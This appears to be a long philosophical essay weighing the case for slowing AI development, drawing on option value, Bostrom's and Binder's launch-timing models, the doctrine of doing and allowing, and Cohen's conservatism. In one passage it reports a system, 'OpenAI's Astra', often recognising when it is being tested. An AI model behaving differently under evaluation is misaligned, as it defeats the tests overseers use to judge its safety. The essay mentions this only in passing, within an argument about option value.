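A person can think a death that delay allows is as bad as a death that a launch causes, and still want AI development to slow down. She only has to believe that a later launch would be safer by enough to outweigh the deaths during the delay.

### What waiting keeps open

A government that delays a launch can change its mind next year, but nobody can undo a launch that kills everyone. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974 for decisions that permanently damage the natural environment.

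Suppose a government can launch a system this year or next. It thinks the system has an 80% chance of being safe and a 20% chance of being dangerous. Launching a safe system brings 100 units of benefit, and launching a dangerous one does 300 units of harm. Launching this year is therefore worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 units on average, which is better than never launching, which is worth zero.

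Now suppose that a year of tests would reveal whether the system is safe, and that the delay does 10 units of harm because patients die waiting. The government launches next year if the system proves safe and abandons it otherwise. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 units, which is 50 more than launching now, even with the harm of delay counted in full. If the tests were imperfect but never failed a safe system, waiting would still be better as long as they caught more than one dangerous system in six.

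The advantage of waiting disappears if nobody learns anything. The government would face the same odds next year, and the launch would be worth only 10 units after subtracting the harm of delay. This could happen if the system recognises when it is being tested, as OpenAI's Astra often did. Waiting might still help if researchers used the year to make the system safer.

Option value also depends on the government being able to end the delay. In the example, waiting is better only if the chance that the one-year delay becomes permanent is below 62.5%. If a dangerous launch did 150 units of harm instead of 300, that limit would fall to 25%. Barnett estimates a 10% to 50% chance that lasting restrictions will hold up advanced AI for more than a decade. That whole range is below the first limit, but only part of it is below the second. A supporter of waiting therefore needs some idea of how much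 harm a dangerous launch would do before dismissing his worry.

Rivals can also take away the option to wait. Real options theory, the standard economic account of investment under uncertainty, predicts that people will hold back when the uncertainty is extreme. Yet, as Tan points out in *The Suicide Region*, the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. He models their race as a pre-emption game, in which each side can gain by moving first. A country that waits alone may lose its lead without making the world any safer, so option value supports an agreement to slow down more strongly than it supports one country stopping by itself.

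Some of the harm from delay is irreversible too, because a later launch can't help patients who died while a government waited. But the people still alive after a mistaken delay can learn from it and correct it, whereas extinction would leave no one to do so.

### Counting future generations

How much worse extinction is than the deaths of everyone now alive depends on whether possible future people count. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) examines what follows if they do, and its argument at first seems to favour haste. Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10 trillion stars, and that about 10 billion people could live around an average one. On these figures, each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than 10 trillion potential human lives. The estimate is very speculative, but the argument only needs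 the number to be huge.

Bostrom argues that someone who wants there to be as many good lives as possible should put reducing existential risk ahead of advancing technology as fast as possible. By existential risk he means the danger of an outcome that destroys intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limits what it can become. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people could realistically change the date of settling them by only years or decades. A delay would therefore waste a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction would waste all of it. He concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

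Bostrom's figure follows if the future lasts a billion years and every year is equally valuable, because 1% of a billion years is 10 million years. But this assumes that humanity stays safe almost indefinitely once it gets through the present dangers. If a 0.1% chance of extinction remained in every future year, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average, and reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about ten years. That is a millionth of Bostrom's figure, but still longer than the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

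His definition also creates a difficulty for supporters of a ban. If humanity cannot achieve its potential without superintelligence, a permanent ban might itself be an existential catastrophe. A pause that cut the risk of extinction by two percentage points but raised the chance of a permanent ban by three could then be a mistake. The comparison isn't exact, because people could go on living good lives for a very long time under a permanent ban, but not after extinction.

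In his 2003 paper, Bostrom also considers a person-affecting view. If nobody now alive will live to see the settlement of space, extinction would cut about 40 years from each existing life. He compares that loss with the toll of poverty, hunger and disease. If some people might live to see it, they have to balance the risk of dying of old age against that of dying in a catastrophe. Bostrom attempts that balance for superintelligence in his 2026 paper. There he leaves the impersonal view for another occasion and does not retract his earlier conclusion about it.

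### Background risk against the risk of launch

Even on the impersonal view, waiting forever would be a mistake, because a nuclear war or an engineered disease could destroy humanity first. Bostrom cites Binder's simple 2021 model of this problem. In the model, background risk accumulates with every year of waiting, while the launch poses a one-time risk that shrinks as safety research advances. A successful launch ends all the danger, and a failed one kills everyone. The aim is to give humanity the best chance of surviving.

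If the launch happens after t years, that chance is:

S(t) = e^(−mt) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))

Here m is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, and p₀ and r mean the same as in Bostrom's formula. The first factor is the chance that humanity survives until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch succeeds.

The probability that launching at a given moment causes a catastrophe is p. Waiting raises the chance of a successful launch at a yearly rate of r × p, while background dangers lower it at a yearly rate of m × (1 − p). The best time to launch is when these rates are equal, which happens at p = m/(m + r).

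Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year and research removes a tenth of the remaining launch risk each year, so that r is 0.105. The launch should then wait until the launch risk has fallen to about 0.9%, which takes 29 years if it starts at 20%. With the same assumption about research, Bostrom's 2026 model recommends launching at 18.6%. The two models have almost the same structure, but their answers differ because they use different hazards of waiting. Bostrom sets the hazard at 2.5% a year because he counts the deaths of individuals, whereas here it is the 0.1% yearly chance that humanity as a whole comes to an end.

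A government that thinks mainly of its own country would use a number in between. If it put the chance of its own destruction at 1% a year, perhaps because it feared a nuclear attack, it would accept a launch risk of about 8.7%. Its leaders could act rationally for their own people and still launch a system with nine times the risk that humanity should accept.

### Replies to Bostrom's 2026 paper

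Bostrom's 2026 paper shocked some of the people who had learned from him, because he had long been a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. One of them, the mathematician Olle Häggström, agrees in *Full speed ahead!* that superintelligence could extend lives enormously if its makers get it right, but he objects that the paper counts only people alive now. The paper discusses people's concern for their relatives, but only for relatives who already exist, so its calculation leaves out any concern a reader has for later generations.

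Häggström also doubts that people want what the model assumes. He imagines asking an average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, and expects them to refuse even 1%. He cites no survey for this, and such a refusal might reflect status quo bias. But overriding it on the grounds that people are confused about their own wishes would be paternalistic, and Häggström rejects paternalism when it means a large chance that everyone dies.

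His remaining objection is that developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before launching superintelligence. He does not ask for everyone's consent, because that would amount to a prohibition.

The argument from consent, unlike the arguments about expected consequences, relies on a moral difference between doing and allowing. Patients who die during a delay have not agreed to it, yet Häggström's essay does not require consent for a decision to wait. Someone who gave acts and omissions equal weight would require consent for both or for neither. Many people think that imposing a new danger requires permission in a way that leaving an old one in place does not, and they may be right. But if the difference between doing and allowing had no moral weight, this part of the case for slower AI would fail.

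Häggström does not simply side with future generations against present ones. In a 2016 book he wrote that he felt "extremely uneasy" at the thought of politicians taking literally an impersonal calculation by Bostrom, which held that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. That calculation and the one in the 2026 paper can both justify drastic policies based on a few uncertain numbers. Häggström also worried that the 2026 paper would encourage Amodei to hurry, although Amodei has since called for slower progress.

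Readers who discussed the paper online raised similar complaints, and one of them restated its arithmetic as a lottery. Suppose a government could kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. The average would be 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people can expect without superintelligence. Launching superintelligence with a 97% risk of killing everyone would give the same average, and Bostrom says that the catastrophe probability can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Most people would find the lottery monstrous, yet it is arguably better than the launch because the survivors could have descendants.

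Bostrom answered that his simplest model identifies the risk at which life expectancy stops rising, and does not imply that such a risk is acceptable. He noted that the lottery would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives. He also suggested that there may be reasons to judge killing people differently from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the consequences were parallel. This last answer relies on the distinction between doing and allowing, but anyone who accuses supporters of delay of omission bias has to set that distinction aside. If people can use it to excuse the risk of a launch, supporters of delay may use it to excuse the deaths that waiting allows.

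Another complaint was that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity on a faint hope of immortality. On Bostrom's figures, a very faint hope would not have been enough, since the gamble is worth taking only if its chance of success is above about 3%. But a generation that took the gamble with a 5% chance of success would probably have been the last, and nobody now alive would have been born.

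Several readers argued that existing people care whether humanity survives them, so their wishes should count even on a person-affecting view. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations, whom they often burden with debt. He described the person-affecting view as only one component of a more plausible ethics. In a note introducing the online version, he wrote that the best timeline all things considered would depend on important factors the paper does not cover, and that he might never write the planned impersonal analysis. Given that note, his paper offers people who care about future generations little reason to give up a preference for slower AI.

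### The case for stopping now

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further than Häggström in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Bostrom, they want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, its computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. They propose a treaty with no end date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps after genetically engineered geniuses have worked out how to do it safely.

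They regard catastrophe as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence soon. If they are right, the ban follows even from a calculation that counts only people alive now. With a 99% chance of catastrophe, an immediate launch would leave people with an average of 14 years of life instead of 40. Under Bostrom's formula, the best wait would be about 16 years if research removed a tenth of the risk each year, and about 35 years if it removed a hundredth. If research made no progress, it would be best never to launch. On their view, the ban has to be global because a single builder anywhere would be enough to kill everyone.

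Their proposal therefore does not depend on favouring omissions, but it does depend heavily on an extreme estimate of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 5% would reach the opposite conclusion from the same formula.

More moderate supporters of a pause disagree about when it should begin. A common view is that developers should continue until systems are nearly finished, then stop so that researchers can study them. In 2026 some advocates replied that nobody can time a pause that precisely, because governments would have to agree on terms, learn to monitor data centres and persuade the public while systems kept improving. They argued that a first pause would show that pausing is possible and create the institutions and procedures for a second. They also warned that waiting until the danger is obvious would mean starting much too late.

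This is a serious problem for Bostrom's advice to develop quickly and pause before launch. The pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show that a company can stop its own work, but not that rival companies and countries can stop together at short notice. But Bostrom warns that after an early pause, people might conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when it would be useful. Some online critics think the Covid restrictions had this effect, leaving part of the public less willing to accept such measures again.

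### How a pause could backfire

Background dangers might also grow during a pause, and Bostrom thinks a successful superintelligence could help control them. He cites a 2020 paper in which Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that humanity is in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. If so, faster growth could improve the long-run odds of survival even if it raised the danger for a while.

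The risks of a pause depend on who carries it out. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading developer uses up some of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator, but he thinks current leads are a few months, so such a pause could not last the years that some supporters want.

A government moratorium could last longer, but it might exempt national security work and so move AI development into the military, with less public oversight and more emphasis on destructive uses. Badly designed rules could also burden useful applications without making dangerous ones safer. An international prohibition might prevent the shift to the military if inspectors could verify it. If enforcement were weak, the work would continue in secret or in the least cooperative states, while strong enforcement might require a global system of control that later becomes oppressive.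 Bostrom sees more promise in a limited agreement under which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

He gives no probabilities for these outcomes, so his list cannot show that a pause would do more harm than good. Fast development carries some of the same dangers, since governments can militarise AI or use it to concentrate power without a pause. Calls for a pause could do good even if they failed, for example by attracting money to safety research. Still, supporters of slower AI who give equal weight to acts and omissions have to count the harm a failed pause would do, just as they ask developers to count the harm of a failed launch.

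### The estimates that decide the matter

The best length of delay depends mainly on the initial probability of catastrophe, how fast safety research progresses and how much weight future people are given. The table uses Bostrom's formula for people alive now and Binder's model for humanity's survival, with a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year.

| Starting catastrophe probability | Share of the risk that research removes each year | Best wait for people alive now | Best wait for humanity's survival |
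|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | 16 years |
| 20% | 1% | None | 79 years |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 years | 29 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 7 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 170 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 8 years |

The two views lead to similar launch dates when safety research is fast, because a few years remove most of the risk, and they differ most when it is slow. If the starting risk is 50% and research removes 1% of it a year, people who count only the living should launch at once, and people who care only about humanity's survival should wait 170 years. The waiting times for people who count only the living are too short, because they assume that 2.5% of people die each year, which is too high. Correcting this would not close a 170-year gap.

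The figures for humanity's survival leave out everyone who dies during the wait. At the present rate of about 62 million deaths a year, about 1.8 billion people would die during a 29-year wait, many of whom superintelligence might have saved. Someone who cares about both present and future people would probably choose a shorter wait.

They also depend on the background risk, which nobody can measure well. If it were 1% a year instead of 0.1%, the 29-year wait would fall to about eight years. And research may not keep removing a tenth of the remaining risk each year for decades. If progress stopped after ten years, a starting risk of 20% would have fallen to about 7%. Launching would then be best, because further waiting would add background risk without making the launch safer.

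## The case that favouring omissions, or what already exists, is no bias

Bostrom's formula gives equal weight to a death caused by a launch and a death allowed by a delay. Many moral philosophers reject that weighting because they accept the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. If they are right, the people in the experiments who judged harmful acts more severely than harmful omissions may have noticed a real moral difference.

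### What a constraint against harming protects

Philippa Foot compared two dilemmas, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. A judge can stop a riot that will kill five innocent people only by framing and executing an innocent man. The driver of a runaway trolley will kill five people if he stays on his track and one if he steers onto another. Foot thought the judge must not kill the man but the driver may switch tracks. The judge would be killing one person to avoid letting five die, whereas the driver will kill somebody whatever he does.

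Foot explained the difference between doing and allowing harm by the chain of events that leads to the harm. Someone who starts the chain, or keeps it going when it would have stopped, does the harm. Someone who removes an obstacle from its path, or declines to interrupt it, allows the harm. This differs from the distinction between acting and not acting, because an actor who stays at home spoils the play without doing anything. Psychologists usually vary whether a person acts, so their experiments test Foot's distinction only approximately.

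Foot thought that the right not to suffer interference is generally stronger than the right to receive help. Warren Quinn supported this view by arguing that if others could injure a man whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his body would in effect belong to the community. His body is his own only if his say over it can override the greater needs of others.

Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this reason is incomplete because Quinn had not shown what is special about rights against interference. She argued that he might equally have given priority to rights over the upper half of the body. In *If This Is My Body*, Woollard (2013) tries to fill the gap with two cases. A snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he reaches a hospital. In one case, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, and Bob could block it with his car but would then reach the hospital too late. In the other,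 the boulder is blocking Bob's road, and if he pushes it aside it will roll down the slope and kill Victor. Most people think Bob may drive past in the first case but may not push the boulder in the second.

Woollard argues that people need two protections if anything is to truly belong to them. Others must not damage it without permission, and others must not be entitled to use it just because they need it. Pushing the boulder would violate Victor's control of his body, while a duty to block it would give Victor the use of Bob's car and Bob's life. A constraint against doing harm and a permission to allow it together provide both protections.

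The same reasoning explains why killing one person to save several is usually wrong. Frances Kamm imagines a driver taking five people to a hospital for the anti-venom they need to survive a plague of snakes. A healthy man is blocking the road, and the driver will be too late unless she runs him over. If saving five lives justified running him over, his body would be available to anyone with a large enough group to save.

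Woollard does not think the protection is absolute, but she insists that it must have force in emergencies. A critic can ask why people should have this kind of authority over their bodies instead of a weaker claim that treats doing and allowing alike. Woollard answers that anything weaker fails to recognise a person's relationship to her own body. Someone who cares only about how many people survive will probably not find this persuasive.

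### An argument against launching

The doctrine supports an argument about superintelligence:

1. Launching superintelligence imposes a risk of death on people who have not agreed to it.
2. A developer that holds its system back fails to save people but does not harm them.
3. Imposing a risk of death needs more justification than failing to save people from an equal risk.
4. Launching therefore needs more justification than holding back, even if both would lead to the same expected number of deaths.

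A poisoner whose victim had a 20% chance of surviving has still killed him if he dies, so the fact that a launch would probably kill nobody seems a weak reason for a developer to dispute premise 1. It is less clear whether the developer or the system would be doing the killing. Woollard notes that we don't usually say someone did a harm that came about wholly through another's independent will, and a superintelligence might have a will of its own. But a developer who foresaw the danger would have a weak excuse, like a man who releases a tiger in a town. In later work Woollard argues that how the doctrine applies to people who design and use machines depends partly on norms that nobody has yet established.

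The developer might also say that a rival would have launched anyway. Howard-Snyder describes Franz, an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. Franz still killed the prisoner, and Howard-Snyder thinks Hans's readiness does not lessen Franz's wrongdoing at all. Someone who counts only outcomes has more reason to accept the developer's excuse, because holding back saves nobody if a rival launches an equally dangerous system on the same day.

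Premise 1 also depends on consent. Häggström would accept the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, but Quinn's reasoning seems to require more, because a majority cannot give away the minority's say over their own bodies. Requiring everyone's agreement would rule out any launch and also ordinary activities such as driving, which endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it. Woollard can avoid this result because she allows strong reasons to override the protection. On her view, the lack of consent counts heavily against a launch but does not by itself rule it out.

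Premise 2 is most plausible when a company holds back its own system. Jeff McMahan imagines that your accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to give 10% of your income to a starving village. If you phone to stop him, you have acted, but you have only allowed the villagers to die. Woollard extends the example to villagers who have lived for a year on the interest from your bank account, and thinks that withdrawing the money would still only allow harm. On her account, a company that switched off its own medical system would also only be allowing deaths, though patients who had come to rely on the system might find this hard to accept.

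Stopping someone else's launch may be different. In McMahan's example, a person jumps from a burning building towards a firefighter's net, and an enemy then removes the net. McMahan and Woollard would say that the enemy does harm. Samuel Rickless thinks that removing a net only allows harm, and that the enemy's malice distorts our judgement. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put such cases in a category between doing and allowing. A law that keeps a rival's cure from patients is more like removing the net than like the telephone call, so premise 2 may not cover governments.

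The permission to allow harm has another limit. Bob may drive past Victor because Bob would die if he stopped. A company with a safe cure, and nothing to lose by releasing it, would be more like someone who refuses to throw a life preserver to a drowning man. A developer therefore cannot justify holding back just because it would be allowing deaths rather than causing them. It also needs the claim in premise 1 that saving the patients would put other people at risk.

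### Objections from Rachels, Bennett and Kagan

Critics of the doctrine deny premise 3, that imposing a risk needs more justification than failing to save. James Rachels compared two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, finds the boy unconscious under the water, and watches him die. Rachels thought Smith had behaved no worse than Jones, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

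Scott Hill replies that the cases differ because Jones could either kill or let die, while Smith could only kill. Hill adds a third case, in which a man finds his cousin already drowning and kills him anyway, and judges this man worse than both Smith and Jones. Kamm asks whether it would be permissible to kill each man if that would bring the boy back to life. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones, which suggests that people see a difference between the cases.

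Quinn replies that the doctrine concerns how much justification an act needs, whereas Rachels asks how bad two unjustified acts are. The police need less justification to enter a home than an ordinary citizen does, yet an unjustified police raid is at least as bad as an ordinary break-in. Smith and Jones have no justification, so they can be equally wicked even if killing is usually harder to justify.

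If Quinn is right, the doctrine is a poor defence of the students who blamed the tennis player more for recommending the dressing than for staying silent, since he had no justification for either. It is a better defence of people who would accept only a few vaccine deaths, because they were deciding how much benefit justifies causing a death. The choice between launching and waiting raises the same question.

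Shelly Kagan also rejects Rachels's inference, although he is a critic of the doctrine. Rachels assumes that if a factor matters, it must make a difference in every pair of otherwise identical cases, as though each factor added a fixed amount to the total. Kagan asks why factors should add up instead of, say, multiplying. If they multiply, a factor makes no difference when another factor is zero.

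He objects that the doctrine's defenders have not found a distinction between doing and allowing harm that both fits our judgements and matters morally. Suppose the test for doing harm is whether the harm would have happened had the person never existed. A new king refuses food to his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance, and the brother starves. Without the king, the brother would have inherited the throne and lived, so by this test the king killed him. Yet the king plainly let him starve. If the test is instead whether the harm would have happened had the person behaved differently, every case of allowing harm becomes a case of doing it.

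Woollard's account deals more easily with the king's case, because the food belongs to him and he only declines to share it. But her account depends on who owns what, and the king has the food only because he was born first. Critics who think property itself needs justifying may doubt that it can support such an important distinction.

Jonathan Bennett instead held that a person does harm if most of the ways she could have behaved would have avoided it, and allows harm if most of them would not. She does harm if she pours salt on a slug, since almost anything else she might have done would have spared it, but allows harm if she leaves the slug in the path of a car, since almost anything else she might have done would also have left it there. Bennett concluded that this difference in the number of alternatives has no moral importance. He thought killing seems worse because it is usually easier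 to avoid killing someone than to save someone. If a developer could launch or shelve a system with equal ease, Bennett would see no reason to judge deaths that result from launching it differently from deaths that result from shelving it.

Quinn answered with a case in which Bill will die if Henry keeps still, because dust will settle and complete a bomb's circuit. Any movement by Henry would prevent the explosion, so by Bennett's test Henry kills Bill by keeping still. Most people would say he only lets Bill die. Bennett replied that a person who finds himself sitting on someone's chest, and stays there while she suffocates, surely does harm by keeping still.

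These exchanges weaken several definitions but don't settle whether the distinction matters. Bennett and Kagan can argue that forty years of failed definitions suggest there is nothing to define, but people draw many important distinctions, such as the one between a child and an adult, without a definition that covers every case.

### Risks that also benefit the people at risk

A surgeon who cuts into a patient may kill her, but needs no extraordinary justification if the operation improves her chances. Launching a superintelligence that might cure nearly every disease could seem similar, because the people it might kill are also the people it might save. Victor, by contrast, gains nothing when Bob pushes the boulder.

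But surgery is permissible because the patient has agreed to it as well as because it improves her odds. Quinn's constraint protects people only from harm they do not accept. A surgeon who operated on a competent patient against her will would wrong her even if the operation were likely to lengthen her life. Bostrom's comparison of a launch to heart surgery leaves out this consent. Surgeons do sometimes operate on unconscious patients, presuming that they would agree, but most of the world's population is able to decide for itself, and some people would refuse.

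A launch also differs from surgery because a surgeon can operate on one patient and not another, while a single launch decision covers everyone, including healthy young people who can wait for a safer system and seriously ill people who probably cannot.

The doctrine also has trouble with remote risks. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that it leads to paralysis, because almost everything a person does will cause some unforeseeable harm in the distant future. If doing harm is especially hard to justify, people should apparently do as little as possible. A natural reply is that our acts are just as likely to cause unforeseeable benefits. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, report the answer that doing good has no special moral weight to cancel the extra weight of doing harm.

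Charlotte Unruh thinks the constraint against doing harm applies to acts that raise someone's risk of harm, judged beforehand. A trip to the shops may alter who lives and dies in a thousand years, but as far as anyone can tell it raises nobody's risk. Launching an AI with a 5% chance of killing everyone sharply raises a healthy 22-year-old's risk of dying this year, but lowers the risk for someone who would otherwise die this month. Unruh's reply therefore leaves the constraint in place for most people but weakens it for the patients with the most to gain.

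If the constraint can be outweighed, its strength affects how long a developer should wait. A crude measure of that strength is the number of deaths a person would allow to avoid causing one, which the table uses as a multiplier. The table assumes 8.2 billion people, 62 million deaths a year that a successful launch would end at once, and research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. It counts deaths, not years of life, and ignores future generations.

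| Deaths allowed to avoid causing one | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait from a 5% starting risk | Wait from a 20% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no constraint) | 7.6% | None | 9 years |
| 2 | 3.8% | 3 years | 16 years |
| 5 | 1.5% | 11 years | 24 years |
| 10 | 0.76% | 18 years | 31 years |

With a starting risk of 5%, someone who gives no extra weight to causing death would launch immediately, while someone who would allow two deaths to avoid causing one would wait about three years, and neither would be making an arithmetic error. None of the philosophers discussed here says how much extra weight causing death should get. Some would object to assigning a number, since a person's right not to be killed may not trade against other lives at a fixed rate. Someone who wants a delay of decades on these grounds still has to explain why the constraint against causing death is that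 strong.

### Loyalty to valuable things that already exist

The doctrine of doing and allowing bears on omission bias, while a separate defence from the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen bears on status quo bias. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a preference for keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Sometimes the reason is a person's special relationship with the thing, such as a bride's attachment to her wedding dress. Cohen also thinks that people should value a thing as the particular thing it is, not only for the amount of value it contains. He adds more briefly that people should accept some things as given.

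Pugh and colleagues illustrate the idea with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo could have destroyed the statue and used its rare material to carve an even more beautiful Eve. Cohen would say Michelangelo should keep *David*. Pugh and colleagues suspect much of the reluctance to destroy it comes from the statue's long history. If Michelangelo had finished Eve yesterday and could replace her today with something better, far fewer people would object.

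Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, uses Cohen's principle to argue that preferring the status quo can be fully rational. He uses "status quo bias" without implying a mistake. If a bias is unjustified by definition, the preferences he defends are not biases. One of his examples is the biblical Job, whose children die and who later has ten more. Job should not regard the new children as a satisfactory replacement, even if they are just as good.

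Not every preference for what already exists is justified. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road without accidents, expense or confusion. Many people would say the mere fact that Britons drive on the left is no reason to refuse. Driving on the left is useful but has no value of its own.

Cohen's principle gives a reason to keep existing things that people cherish for their own sake. People do not cherish a rate of progress in this way, so the principle seems to give no reason to keep the present pace of AI development. It may give a reason to protect things that rapid AI progress could destroy, such as languages, skilled trades, or institutions in which people govern themselves, but keeping the present pace might be a poor way to protect them.

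Nebel thinks that Cohen's principle offers a "partial" rescue from the reversal test. Someone who opposes both an increase and a decrease in human intelligence can say that either would damage existing ways of life that are worth preserving. That is a reason against either change, but the benefits of a change may still outweigh it. Cohen thought that Bostrom and Ord's test did not apply to him, because it concerns the value of consequences and he was not telling people to maximise value. Nebel disagrees, since a world in which people preserve valuable things may be better partly because they preserve them.

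A blog essay, *Against Conservatism About Value*, objects that people are known to favour the status quo irrationally, so a theory on which they should favour it looks like the same error in philosophical form. This is a fair reason to distrust the intuition about the statue, but a weaker reason to distrust the judgement about Job, because hardly anyone thinks a parent is mistaken to refuse to exchange one child for a better one.

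### How much loss loyalty could justify

Cohen did not say how strong the preference should be, and in a version of the paper quoted by the blogger Harry (2007) in *The Truth in Conservatism*, he asks readers not to expect an answer. He accepted that a sufficiently better replacement could justify the loss, and according to Pugh and colleagues he held that justice always takes priority. Nebel warns that people may give the principle too much weight and use it as a rationalisation. He thinks injustice and harm matter more in most cases than preserving valuable things.

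Suppose, for illustration, that someone values existing things 10% more because they exist. She would refuse to swap an institution worth 100 for one worth 105, but would accept one worth 115. Loyalty of that strength could justify forgoing some wealth or convenience, or a modest improvement in how well an institution works, but not letting tens of millions of people die to preserve existing customs.

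Loyalty also counts in favour of the patients, who are existing people whom others love. Cohen's principle gives a reason to keep them alive that it does not give for creating new people. Pugh and colleagues argue that life-extending drugs would conserve existing value, and that the principle favours extending present lives over adding new generations. A supporter of faster AI could also use the principle, if superintelligence would save those lives. But a catastrophe would destroy everything the principle protects, so we cannot use the principle to decide the pace of AI without estimating the risk.

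The principle bears more directly on how quickly society changes. Pugh and colleagues use Cohen's example of All Souls College in Oxford, which could install electricity in a week without losing its identity. A modern glass tower in the main quadrangle would damage that identity however slowly it was built. They leave open whether some radical changes can respect existing value only if they are gradual. If so, slower AI development might allow schools, professions and governments to adapt without losing what people value in them, but if the eventual change would damage those things at any speed, as the tower would, a slower pace only postpones the damage.

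### Permission to hold back

In 3:16 AM's *On Doing and Allowing Harm*, Woollard says she has a moral reason to run a marathon for a life-saving charity, but that nobody may demand that she justify not running it. A researcher who declines to build superintelligence can claim a similar freedom, even if the system might have cured many people. That freedom does not oblige anyone else to decline, or by itself entitle the researcher to stop others from building it.

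The constraint against harming goes further, since it can make a launch wrong, but it does not imply that waiting has better consequences. Someone who follows the last row of the table, starting from a 20% risk, waits 22 years longer than someone who treats all deaths alike. On the table's assumptions, about 1.4 billion people die during those extra years, while expected deaths from the launch fall by about 560 million. A defender of the constraint can accept both figures and still refuse to launch.

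Nebel's view that acting rightly can itself make an outcome better offers one way to resist that concession. In his example, two strangers are drowning, and someone could save them only by taking a lifebuoy from his mother, who would then drown. Nebel finds it plausible that the world in which the strangers die is better overall, because the son acts rightly in it. But the two outcomes in his example differ by only one life, and acting rightly would have to be worth hundreds of millions of lives to reverse the comparison in the table.

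## Which choice about AI counts as doing nothing

To accuse someone of omission bias, a critic has to know what would happen if that person did nothing, and to accuse them of status quo bias, what already exists. Both accusations need a baseline, the state or course of events against which a choice counts as a change. People who argue about AI use at least three baselines: today's level of capability, today's rate of progress, and today's rules.

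While AI is advancing, its level and its rate of progress cannot both stay the same, just as a moving car cannot keep both its speed and its position. The table covers only the case where every country follows the same policy.

| Policy | Today's level of capability | Today's rate of progress | Today's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new limits, and progress stays steady | Changes | Stays | Stay |
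| No new limits, and progress speeds up by itself | Changes | Changes | Stay |
| A law that holds progress to today's rate | Changes | Stays | Change |
| A pause that companies agree among themselves | Stays | Changes | Stay |
| A compulsory pause | Stays | Changes | Change |

A compulsory pause would keep AI capabilities at their current level but change the rate of progress and the rules companies work under. Supporters can accurately say that it leaves the world as it is, because next year's models would be no stronger than this year's, and opponents can say just as accurately that it overturns the existing order, because a new law would force companies to abandon their plans. Attachment to the status quo will lead people to like or dislike the pause depending on whether they want to preserve a world without superintelligence or the present rules. An accusation of status quo bias therefore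 means little until the critic names the baseline.

Even the level of capability is hard to hold constant. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposes a moratorium, pointed out in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that most proposals would stop work on software but not on chips. Better chips make it cheaper for an existing model to draft many ideas, compare them and check its own work. She expected the computing power that a given sum buys to keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, which would make AI systems at least 16 times faster after ten years. She also expected any realistic pause to leave out some countries, where progress would continue a little more slowly. Such a pause would preserve none of the three baselines, because the world's level of capability would keep rising while the rate and the rules both changed.

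### The same bias in a laboratory and a parliament

What counts as doing nothing also depends on who is choosing. The table describes a country with no limits on AI development in force.

| Actor | The act | The omission | Where omission bias pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with a finished system | Launching it | Keeping it in the laboratory | Towards restraint |
| Rival developer, after the first has paused | Stopping its own work too, or rushing to take the lead | Carrying on with its planned work | Towards its usual speed |
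| Legislature | Passing a law that slows development | Leaving the rules alone | Towards permissiveness |
| Voter | Campaigning or voting for limits | Staying at home | Towards whatever happens without her, which at present is permissiveness |

Suppose a person with omission bias counts each death she causes as two and each death she allows as one. Launching a medical system would kill 1,000 people, and holding it back would leave 1,500 patients to die. If she runs the company, she counts the launch as 2,000 deaths and holding back as 1,500, so she holds the system back, although a launch would lead to fewer deaths. If she is a legislator deciding whether to forbid the launch, she counts the ban as 3,000 deaths and the launch as 1,000, so she allows it.

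Now suppose that the launch would kill 1,500 people and the delay 1,000. As head of the company she again holds the system back, this time with the better result. As a legislator she counts the 1,000 deaths from a ban as 2,000, so she again allows the launch, although a ban would save 500 lives. The same bias that made her too cautious as head of the company in the earlier case makes her too permissive as a legislator in this one.

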